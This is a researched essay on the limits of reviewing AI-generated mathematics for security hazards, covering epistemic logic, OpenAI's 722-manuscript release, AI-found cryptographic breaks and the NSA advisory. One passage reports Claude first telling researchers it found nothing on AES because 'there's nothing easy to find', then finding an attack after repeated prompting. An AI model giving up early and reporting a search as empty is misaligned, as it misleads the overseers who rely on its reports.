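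Bhavani Thuraisingham, then at the American research organisation MITRE, proved in 1990 that the general problem, which security researchers call the inference problem, is undecidable. They worried that someone with a low clearance might use a military database to deduce a secret from facts that were not secret. Thuraisingham and her colleagues nevertheless designed inference controllers, which are programs that test an answer against a fixed set of rules before the user sees it. Such a program can catch only the deductions that its rules describe.

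Mathematics belongs with the undecidable cases, because its background knowledge includes arithmetic. But the exact amounts of computation needed for databases don't carry over. Benedikt and colleagues assume that outsiders know each published table is complete, and they find that this can make the problem significantly harder. In the example, the list of doctors gives Smith away because outsiders know it is complete. Published mathematics has no such guarantee. A database owner does have an easier job in one respect, because the owner can write down the secret and the rules in advance, while someone reviewing a theorem may have to think of the hazard first.

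### 722 manuscripts in a day

Each of these estimates covers one new theorem. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once, all produced largely by one unreleased model. They form 372 families. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent.

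Nobody had finished checking whether the results were true. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalized 300 main results in Lean, about 42 per cent of the 719 manuscripts that remained after three withdrawals. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes The Economist, which found checking code for only 127 papers. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half of the results had appeared without full verification. These counts may not all refer to the same thing, but by each of them, about half of the material or more lacked a complete machine check.

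OpenAI withdrew three of the papers a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts to repair proofs, correct claims, clarify assumptions and update a citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Leech and colleagues point out that repairs on this scale are normal in advanced mathematics. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

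The papers also depend on one another. One claims that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that its proof relies on two other results from the same release that were still unconfirmed. Four papers cite a new theorem about the zeros of the zeta function. A reviewer who combined each new theorem only with older mathematics would miss such connections. The 372 families form 69,006 pairs, and combining every pair with each of 250,000 known results gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ checks. At one second each, they would take about 550 years.

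Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* says that human validation "could take years", and Signal Desk's headline says that mathematicians will need years to make sense of the release, but none of the reports gives a figure. If one specialist needed a month for each manuscript, all 719 would take about 60 years of work, or one year for 60 specialists. The month is only a guess, and the specialists would have to come from the right fields. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area of number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and OpenAI had formally verified one. The Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức reports that the mathematician Terence Tao told an audience that the model had solved about a dozen problems in his field and that he had not had time to read all the proofs.

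Machines may clear much of this backlog. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports how long OpenAI's model spent on an earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. It took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 hours to formalize and verify it. If other proofs need similar times, checking that a result is true takes less time than discovering it, and the total checking time grows roughly in proportion to the number of results.

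Formal checks leave some work for people. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the October release that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the written one. Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the result is probably safe to rely on, but anyone looking for hazards has two sets of intermediate results to examine.

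More fundamentally, checking consequences is a larger task than checking a proof, because Lean is given the finished proof and only checks its steps. To find a hazard, a reviewer has to discover a derivation that nobody has written down. That derivation may depend on several of the other new papers and on a fact about a device that no mathematician has heard of.

Experts can dismiss some consequences quickly. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doubts that anyone will soon use one paper's faster method for the Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing. The method replaces a factor of log n in the running time with log n raised to the power 0.9999999999999. Even if n had a million digits, this would shorten the running time by less than one part in a hundred billion. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that nobody has found a case where the new method for multiplying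 matrices is faster in practice.

These judgments apply to the methods as published. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers would find some. Few people were close to understanding them all. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A reviewer who can't follow an argument can't say what else it might be good for, but an attacker may need only the statement of the theorem.

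## Why can reviewers not see everything that follows from what they know?

Someone can understand every premise of an argument and still not see what follows from them. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody knows the answer, even though millions of people know the rules. Yet the standard logic of knowledge assumes that people know everything that follows from what they know.

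### A logic in which nobody misses anything

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* credits Georg Henrik von Wright with starting the formal study of knowledge in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka with extending it in his book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In the account that grew out of Hintikka's work, a person's information rules out some ways the world could be, called possible worlds, and leaves others open. The person knows a statement if it is true in every world still open to her. A clerk who has read the inventory knows the safe's serial number because she has ruled out every world in which it is different.

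Two principles follow from this definition:

- **Distribution.** An agent who knows p, and knows "if p then q", also knows q. Both statements are true in every open world, so q is true there too.
- **Necessitation.** An agent knows every truth of logic, because these are true in all worlds.

Now suppose that two premises, p and q, together imply the hazard statement h:

1. "If p, then if q then h" is a truth of logic, so the agent knows it by necessitation.
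2. She knows p, so by distribution she knows "if q then h".
3. She knows q, so by distribution she knows h.

Further premises only add more steps like the last two. The agent therefore knows every consequence of what she knows, even one whose shortest derivation would fill a library. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

An omniscient reviewer who knew B and D would already know every hazard statement that follows from them, so she would need no review and reading T would teach her nothing. She could also read other people's encrypted messages, because the factors of an RSA number follow from the number and the axioms of arithmetic. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give this as one reason to change the logic, since reasoning about an adversary who can't factor large numbers requires a model of an agent who is not omniscient.

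Hintikka offered two replies to the problem of logical omniscience. His earlier reply was that someone who denies a consequence of what she knows holds an indefensible position, which she would have to give up once she saw the proof. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (Jago, 2006) argues that both replies fail. Even if the earlier one succeeded, it wouldn't help a reviewer when nobody has found the proof yet.

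### Agents who can miss a consequence

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed in 1988 that an agent must also be aware of a statement in order to know it. If being aware of a statement means having thought of it, their proposal explains why a reviewer overlooks a system she has never heard of. When Kani's theorem appeared in 1997, for example, nobody could have been aware of a statement about SIKE keys. But the proposal doesn't explain why a reviewer can ask the right question and fail to answer it, as cryptographers did from 2011 to 2022 when they asked whether someone could recover the keys.

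The definition also allows "aware" to mean anything. Halpern and Pucella review a theorem that, for any finite list of statements, an awareness model can describe an agent who knows exactly those statements, provided the model may leave her with no open worlds. The same holds for the other main approaches. A framework this flexible can describe any pattern of ignorance after the fact, but it can't predict which consequences a particular reviewer will miss.

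Veikko Rantala's alternative approach lets the agent treat impossible worlds as possible, such as one in which a statement and its negation are both true. In early 2022 a cryptographer might have accepted Kani's theorem, the SIKE specification and the claim that no fast method of recovering SIKE keys existed. No logically possible world makes all of these true. An impossible-worlds model can represent such a person, but an awareness model that requires at least one open world can't, because that world would have to make all her beliefs true at once. A reviewer's ability to picture a world in which T is true and system S is safe therefore proves little, since the picture may contain a contradiction that nobody has noticed.

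In a third approach, algorithmic knowledge, the agent has a procedure that answers "yes", "no" or "?" to each statement, and she knows the statements that get a "yes". If the procedure is sound, she can rely on "yes" and "no", but she learns nothing about the statement from a "?". If a review form offers only "safe" and "dangerous", somebody has to turn every "?" into one of the two.

None of these models explains why some consequences are harder to see than others. The logicians Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets treat that as the central question. Their paper *Logical omniscience as infeasibility* (2014) begins with a dilemma. A rational agent should be able to make simple inferences, but almost every complicated inference consists of simple ones. If the agent can always take the next step, she can take a million steps, which makes her omniscient again.

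In *Logical omniscience as a computational complexity problem*, Artëmov and Kuznets address logical omniscience by considering how long it takes to find proofs. They define an agent as not omniscient if, for every valid claim of the form "she knows F", a proof of F can be found in time polynomial in the length of the claim. The usual logics of knowledge do not meet this condition, because "she knows F" can be short even when a proof of F is extremely hard to find. Justification logics meet it for claims of the form "t is a justification for F", because t records the reasoning, so long reasoning makes the claim long.

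Reviewers can write "we know of no hazard" as easily after an hour's work as after a year's. If they include their reasoning, readers can see how much of the work they have done.

### Why a finite reasoner should ignore most consequences

The philosophers Christopher Cherniak (*Minimal Rationality*, 1986) and Gilbert Harman (*Change in View*, 1986) argued that a finite agent has no duty to derive everything it can.

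Cherniak considered a person who tries to check whether 138 independent beliefs are consistent with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false. The table would have 2¹³⁸ lines. A computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would still need longer than the age of the universe. Better methods exist, but none is known to be fast in every case. Cherniak therefore required only that a rational agent make some of the inferences that would serve its purposes. He also stressed that people keep most of their knowledge in long-term memory and reason only with what they recall at the time.

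Harman argued that any set of beliefs implies endless trivia, and that someone who derived all of it would waste her time and clutter her memory. He also distinguished implication from inference. If your beliefs imply something incredible, you may do better to give up one of them than to accept the conclusion. A reviewer who derives a fast attack on ML-KEM from an unchecked manuscript has therefore found either a mistake in the manuscript or a hazard.

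The argument about memory is weaker for reviewers than for ordinary thinkers, because looking for consequences is their job and a computer has plenty of room for trivia. But their time is still limited, so they have to choose which consequences to pursue before they know which ones matter.

### Surface information and depth information

Hintikka also tried to explain how a deduction can teach people something that their premises already imply. He separated two kinds of information.

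He started from the most detailed descriptions of the world that a language allows with a fixed number of nested phrases such as "for every" and "there is". There are finitely many of these descriptions. Some contradict themselves, but often the contradiction appears only when someone adds further layers of such phrases. He measured surface information over all the descriptions not yet shown to be contradictory, and depth information over only those that are in fact consistent.

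In a simplified case, there are 16 equally weighted descriptions, and a reviewer's premises visibly rule out eight of them. The premises therefore have a weight of 8/16 and carry one bit of information. She then works out that seven of the other eight descriptions contradict themselves. After she deletes these seven, nine descriptions remain, and only one fits the premises. The weight of the premises has fallen to 1/9, so they now carry about 3.2 bits. If h is true in the one description that fits, she has discovered h.

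Her surface information rose from 1 bit to 3.2 bits without any new premises. If none of the remaining nine is contradictory, her depth information was 3.2 bits all along.

A reviewer can't check in general how far her surface information falls short of depth information. An algorithm that computed depth information would reveal which descriptions are contradictory, and therefore which statements are provable. Church showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every statement.

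Hintikka's measure is less useful for estimating danger. It tracks nested phrases, so a deduction that uses only "and", "or" and "not" adds no surface information, however hard it is. Someone can write the problem of factoring a 2,048-bit number as a puzzle of that kind. Solving it would add no surface information, yet it would reveal an RSA key. The search-cost definition given earlier handles this case better because it counts the work needed to solve the puzzle.

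### What a group knows without any member knowing it

In the 1980s and 1990s, logicians turned to studying what groups know. A group has distributed knowledge of h if its members' combined information implies h. In terms of possible worlds, each member rules out some worlds, and h is true in every world that none of them has ruled out. The locksmith, the visitor and the clerk in the earlier example had distributed knowledge of the safe's combination, although none of them knew it.

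Number theorists and cryptographers were in the same position with SIKE, since the number theorists knew Kani's work and the cryptographers knew the key format. The Infineon case shows that the missing member of a group may not be a researcher. The engineers who wrote the company's library knew how it generated primes, so together with anyone who understood Coppersmith's method, they had distributed knowledge of the attack from the day they finished the code.

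Recent AI results suggest that gaps like this are common in mathematics. Paul Erdős's question about primitive sets (sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another) stayed open for about 60 years. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the model found a solution in about 80 minutes. According to the mathematician Terence Tao, the solution revealed a connection no one had described between the way whole numbers are built from primes and the theory of Markov processes, in which each random step depends only on the current state. Specialists were already working in both subjects. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* suspects that the problem was easier than people expected and that "some kind of mental block" had got in the way.

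Sometimes the method for solving a problem is already in print. After an AI system solved another Erdős problem, number 728, Carl Pomerance wrote a short note showing that the methods of one of his earlier papers also solve it. Tao points out that the original question was badly worded, which partly explains why nobody had tackled it properly. He also says that in most previous cases where AI solved an Erdős problem, someone later found a solution in the literature. Since mathematicians can lose track of published answers, they can certainly overlook consequences that nobody has written down.

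Putting the specialists in one room only partly solves the problem. The definition of distributed knowledge assumes that the group draws every conclusion that follows from its combined information, so it again assumes logical omniscience. Real specialists would have to work out which facts to mention to each other and then find the derivation.

### One search before release, many afterwards

Reviewers have to rule out every hazardous consequence before the release date, while anyone who wants to misuse the result needs to find only one and has no deadline.

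Suppose that a large release contains 20 hazards and that reviewers have a 95 per cent chance of catching each one, independently of the others. Their chance of catching all 20 is only about 36 per cent, so they will probably miss at least one. Suppose a thousand groups then search the published results, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of finding a particular hazard that the reviewers missed. After ten years, the chance that at least one group has found it is about 63 per cent, even though each group is far worse at finding hazards than the reviewers.

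The example leaves out some advantages reviewers have. They search first, and they can withhold a result on suspicion without completing the derivation. Many people who search later also have good intentions. Castryck and Decru published their attack before SIKE protected anything important, and cryptographers stopped using SIKE. But a criminal or an intelligence agency that found a hazard would have strong reason to keep it secret.

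### How quickly others build on a result

A deadline matters less if outsiders need decades to find what the reviewers missed. In 2026 some follow-on results took days.

The best-documented case is the gaps between prime numbers. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that some gap below 70 million occurs infinitely often, and by 2014 other mathematicians had reduced the limit to 246. It stayed there for twelve years, until *Bounded gaps between primes* (Stadlmann, 2026) lowered it to 240.

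Proofs of this kind use patterns of whole numbers, such as 0, 2, 6. Mathematicians try to show that the pattern lands on at least two primes infinitely often as it slides along the number line. The length of the pattern is then the limit on the gap. The shortest usable pattern of 50 numbers has length 246, and the shortest with 49 has length 240, so Stadlmann's improvement was the smallest possible. She combined two kinds of estimate for how evenly primes are spread, an older one and a newer one that covers more cases but has restrictions.

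The last stage of Stadlmann's proof was a large computation with polynomials. The proof of the earlier record used polynomials of degree up to 27. Stadlmann stopped at 21 because even that could take days of computing, and wrote that the same method should give a better limit with more resources.

Others soon obtained them. Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026) reports that researchers at Axiom Math built her ideas into an automated proving system and reached a bound of 212 within three days. OpenAI announced 186, obtained with GPT-6 Astra. Song and Yue's preprint *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* (2026), dated 4 September, claimed 236, which the companies had already beaten. A manuscript with the same date, *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), lists GPT-6 Astra as its author, prompted by Romyar Sharifi.

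Some of these results may not have followed from Stadlmann's. On 22 August, before her paper appeared, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the mathematicians' network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour that an AI company already had a much better limit and was holding it back for publicity. According to Chip.pl, Stadlmann published when she did partly because of news of OpenAI's possible work. The limit of 212 is the clearest example of a result that did follow from hers, since Chip.pl reports that mathematicians consider it close to what she could have reached herself with more time and computing power.

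Stadlmann had stated where more computation would help, so Axiom Math knew what to try. Nobody had given a similar hint about Kani's theorem. This makes the episode weaker evidence about hidden hazards than it first appears. It shows that people can exploit an obvious next step within days, and a reviewer who clears a result should assume that they will. But we can't infer from it how long it would take to find a connection between distant fields.

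A search may begin without a published proof. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Tao says that a rumour of someone working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations may be another example, but the facts are in dispute. Scientific American reports that the company developed it over a weekend. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI had already heard by then about a related result he had obtained with Levent Alpöge. The two proofs use similar methods, but OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denies that the pair's work influenced OpenAI's proof.

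### AI reviewers

AI systems could remove some of the human weaknesses described above. A single model is trained on text about both elliptic curves and key formats, so it can connect them without needing specialists from each field to confer. It can also keep trying ideas that a person would find tedious.

The security researcher Olejnik gives an encouraging example in *AI grinding*. A cryptography journal received a paper in May on a system for computing with encrypted data, and published it in August. Olejnik, who has no doctorate in cryptography or mathematics, examined the paper with AI tools that same month and found a fatal flaw on the first day. The system relied on random noise to hide its secret key, but for one family of permitted kinds of noise, an encoding step removes the noise, and anyone can then usually compute the secret key directly from the public one. In another scheme,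 he found that the rules allowed a multiplier of zero, which reduced the security check to 0 = 0.

The journal's reviewers could have caught the flaw with the same tools, but Olejnik found it after publication, when an attacker could have found it too. His task was also easier than a general search for hazards, because the paper described a specific system and claimed that it was secure. A reviewer checking a theorem about curves would first have to work out which systems to test.

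Suppose better AI makes everyone's searches a thousand times as efficient. Reviewers will find many more hazards before release, but outsiders will also be able to find derivations that used to be out of their reach. Reviewers still have to cover every derivation outsiders can reach, and do it by a deadline. A company can avoid this problem for a while by reviewing its results with a model that nobody else has. That advantage shrinks once it releases the model or a rival catches up, while the theorem stays public. theHigherGeometer was discussing OpenAI's limit of 186 on 3 September, and the manuscript that used the same model to reach 182 is dated 4 September.

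It is also hard to estimate how much an AI reviewer misses. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's model produced claimed results on about 9 per cent of the problems in the October release, compared with 45 per cent in an earlier announcement. These very different success rates came from two different sets of problems, and neither set consisted of hidden hazards.

AI can widen the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing how it can be used. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was correct, but James Maynard of Oxford said it was very hard to extract any human understanding from it. Human reviewers of such a proof would depend on other AI systems to work out what else its methods might be used for.

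### What counts as negligence

People usually blame someone for harm only if that person could have foreseen it. If no reviewer can see every consequence, it may seem that nobody is ever to blame for releasing a dangerous theorem.

The law of negligence doesn't go that far, because it asks what a reasonable person would have done with the information available. In a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a review costs $100,000 and would prevent a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is $1 million, so skipping the review would be negligent. But this test depends on knowing the probability, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of a consequence they haven't thought of.

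Courts also don't generally require someone to foresee exactly how harm comes about, as long as they could foresee harm of that kind. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE in 2019, they ran it together with a conventional key exchange. They didn't need to know about Kani's theorem to see that a new system might fail. But this principle needs limits too. Anyone can imagine that some theorem about primes might one day help an attacker, so without limits every number theorist would be negligent for publishing.

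Harman's and Cherniak's arguments suggest that a finite reviewer isn't at fault for failing to derive everything, but can be at fault for skipping an easy check that was likely to matter. Which checks are easy depends on the available tools. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because working radios would have brought the tugs weather warnings. The court did not accept the excuse that most tugs didn't carry radios yet. AI search may come to be treated the same way. Kani couldn't have been negligent in 1997, because SIDH did not exist yet. But a company that publishes hundreds of theorems without first asking its own model how they affect the encryption standards in use will find it harder to say that it could not have known the danger.

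## How have real reviews of mathematics for danger gone?

Mathematicians rarely ask anyone to check a result for danger before publishing it. Cryptography is the main exception. The US government reviewed papers in the field in the 1980s, and in 2026 AI companies, governments and outside cryptographers reviewed several results that AI models had found.

### The voluntary system of the 1980s

In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on his patent application for an encryption device. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, he could have gone to prison for publishing the details. He and his university protested, and the government lifted the order in June. Bobby Ray Inman, then director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, later treated the order as a bureaucratic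 mistake.

Inman still wanted the agency to see academic work before it appeared. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose members included Davida and an NSA lawyer. In February 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which the authors could refuse. Davida dissented, arguing against any restraint on research outside government.

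The totals are uncertain, but the agency seems to have objected to few of the papers it received. That doesn't show how well it judged them, since a dangerous paper that the reviewers missed would look the same in the record as a harmless one.

In January 1987, at the Army's request, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on a method of proving your identity without revealing the secret that proves it. The inventors worked in Israel and had already lectured widely on the method, as Susan Landau recounts in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (1988). The government withdrew the order within days.

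In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle describing two ciphers, and Xerox agreed. A reviewer gave the paper to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. By 1991 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had broken a version of one of the ciphers, Khafre, so publication had exposed its weakness before many people relied on it.

In all these cases officials worried about methods that protect information. Part of the NSA's job was to read foreign messages, so the danger it saw was roughly that foreign governments could encrypt messages it could not read. In 2026 the same agency was urging Americans to install stronger encryption, and it worried about results that break encryption. Reviewers therefore have to agree both on what follows from a theorem and on which of those consequences are harmful.

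The voluntary system also relied on authors to recognize their work as cryptography, so Kani would have had no reason to send the NSA a paper about curves.

### How far ahead must a reviewer look?

Biologists have a more explicit rule. The US government's 2012 policy on "dual-use research of concern" covered life-sciences research that, on current understanding, could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce something that could be "directly misapplied" to pose a significant threat. Reviewers had to consider only 15 listed agents and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect, such as making a vaccine ineffective.

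A 2024 revision widened the policy's scope and replaced "directly misapplied" with a test of whether someone could misuse the result with "no, or only minor, modification". In May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

Both versions confine the review to near consequences. Reviewers have to consider only misuse that can be "reasonably anticipated" and that an attacker could carry out with the result as it stands or with minor modification. Kani's theorem would have passed the review under either limit.

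The limits make sense in a rule that scientists must be able to obey, but they don't show how much danger lies beyond them. The policy also doesn't cover mathematics.

### HAWK and AES

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack on the scheme in June 2026 and published it on 28 July. It also consulted academics, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and timed its report to coincide with a notice on NIST's public mailing list. By then, experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, in two rounds, without finding the symmetry that the attack exploits.

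The attack was easy to check because a computer can run it. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview recovered keys from two HAWK-256 challenges in a few hours on one server, and that the keys were good enough to sign messages. HAWK's designers had published the challenges for this purpose. Anthropic's figure of 60 hours for the discovery includes the time the model spent verifying it.

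The model took a week to find the improved attack on seven-round AES. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They couldn't test the attack by running it, because it needs far too much computation.

Matthew Green makes the same distinction. Anyone can test a complete attack by running the code to see whether it recovers the key, but checking a claim that an infeasible attack has become somewhat faster requires careful reading. A machine-checked proof can help if its formal statement matches the claim. So the breaks that matter most in practice are often the easiest to confirm once someone has found them.

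Anthropic's account of the AES work shows the risk of relying on a model's failure to find something. At first Claude did not take the problem seriously and reported that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find", since AES is the most studied cipher of its kind. A researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas and, after a few more reminders not to settle for easy targets, found the improvement. If the researcher had accepted the first answer, Anthropic would have recorded that a very capable model had examined AES and found nothing.

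Each of the two results cost about $100,000 in computing. At that price, one such search for each of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October would cost about $72 million.

*AI Broke a NIST Candidate* also reports that a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route, so keeping the first attack secret for longer would not have protected HAWK for long.

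### Two weeks with the lattice papers

According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), Anthropic shared its lattice results with several of the group's members, all outside cryptographers, on 16 November 2026. Anthropic also gave drafts to the US government. The cryptographers had the results for two weeks before Anthropic published the papers on 30 November.

They used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate the resources it would need before judging it impractical for now. Their advice allows for the improvements they expect. CIRG recommends choosing the highest security level that each application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems so that engineers can quickly replace a broken scheme. These measures would still help if the attack turned out to be practical already or became practical in a year.

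Anthropic had also tried to turn the attack into a threat to widely deployed systems. The company wrote in its announcement, which thezvi quotes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, that the attack "could not" be extended in this way. That wording is too strong, because the attempt shows only that Anthropic's researchers and models didn't find an extension. The announcement also doesn't describe what they tried or for how long, details that matter a great deal after the experience with AES.

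CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems withstood the attempts, and how much effort they spent on each. Chris Peikert, one of its members, had made a similar request ten days earlier. According to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*, he argued that the lack of information about AI's performance against widely used cryptography was feeding speculation and could push people to abandon sound schemes.

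The review of the mathematics went well, but the secret leaked badly. Knodel notes that *Nature* ran a story on 26 November about a possible cryptographic breakthrough. On 29 November an Anthropic engineer shared the website of the new review group, which had 21 members and had not yet published a statement. Readers took this as a sign that a break was coming, and the engineer had to explain that the group was independent.

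The same day, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted a hash (a short fingerprint) of the main paper's title. Posting a hash lets people prove later that they knew something without revealing it at the time. But Hoskinson hadn't mixed any random characters into the title first, so anyone could hash a guess and compare, and someone had the title by 7:10 the next morning.

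Critics blamed Anthropic for the alarm. The Block reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why the company had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people. The mathematician Elliot Glazer called the weeks of secrecy shameful, since the papers had turned out to be harmless. But two weeks is a short time to show that a new attack on the main post-quantum standards is harmless, and nobody could have known that before the review. Kobeissi's complaint is stronger, because once the reviewers agreed that the results did not affect systems in use, Anthropic could have said so then and published the papers later.

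### What is known about the undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December the NSA told operators of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency as describing a "significant threat". In a second statement that day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA said the advances did not yet present an immediate and widespread threat. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to upgrade, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

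The two statements can both be true because they concern different deadlines, although many readers found them contradictory. A method that can't recover anyone's key today may be able to five years from now, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later.

Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that a US official confirmed the warning concerned a different discovery from the lattice papers. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, and that he too saw no immediate danger.

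In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies confirmed that each had found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. They consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Both are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, years earlier than planned.

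Few outsiders can test the companies' assurance about NIST's post-quantum standards while the methods stay secret, but anyone can now read the proofs in the lattice papers and dispute CIRG's estimate.

Neither company has named the affected systems. The strongest clues suggest that they use elliptic-curve cryptography with 256-bit keys, which protects much internet traffic. In such a system, the public key is a fixed point added to itself a secret number of times. The best published attack for ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to find that number.

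Within hours of the warning, Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the two most common curves of this size, P-256 and Curve25519, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thought that RSA and the larger curve P-384 might be adequate for a while. A larger curve could help because, for example, a hypothetical attack that took as many steps as the cube root of the number of possible keys would take about 2⁸⁵ steps on a 256-bit curve and 2¹²⁸ on a 384-bit one.

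Valsorda's account was an inference, but an unnamed source told NBC News much the same, according to HeadTopics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography*. The source said that unreleased research had sharply shortened the time until attackers could break those two curves, and that RSA was unaffected. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256, as thezvi notes. But Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. He may have meant this as cautious advice about what to replace rather than a description of the discovery.

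If the clues are right, an attacker who reads the warning and watches which systems large companies replace first can guess where to search. Officials probably couldn't have avoided this, since people can't replace a weak system unless somebody tells them which one it is.

Other stories had much less evidence behind them. Rahul Santhanam of Oxford told The Times about rumours that OpenAI and Anthropic had found efficient ways to factor large numbers, according to the Romanian outlet Digi24. He offered no evidence, and the rumours conflict with what NBC's source said about RSA. On 4 December the former drug-company executive Martin Shkreli claimed somebody had proved that ordinary computers can efficiently do whatever quantum computers can. Such a proof would mean that a fast factoring method exists for ordinary computers. OpenAI's Mark Chen flatly denied the claim, and thezvi describes it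 as trolling.

By then the confusion itself had done some damage. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that cryptocurrency prices plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. A US official felt obliged to tell the public that bank accounts were not being drained and that nobody needed to hoard food.

### Should the research slow down?

The New York Times and the Financial Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their research on cryptography before the agency issued its public warning. As of 4 December, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this, according to KIberblick's *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (2026). The reported terms would let only a small, separate team continue the work, in close coordination with the NSA. The agency itself has reportedly been using AI to test cryptographic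 standards for months and keeping the results secret.

The companies did not mention any such request in their statement of 5 December, but they cited the argument against slowing research made by Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) treats this as apparently confirming that their tests continue.

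In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use. She welcomes closer coordination with security agencies but objects to slowing the discoveries themselves. She argues that people trust modern cryptography because researchers have spent decades attacking it in the open, and that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest, disclosed in the article, as co-founder of a company that sells software for computing on encrypted data.

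The parallel attacks on HAWK and the companies' separate discoveries somewhat support her second point. But all of these teams had access to leading AI models, so their results are weak evidence of how soon a group without such models would catch up.

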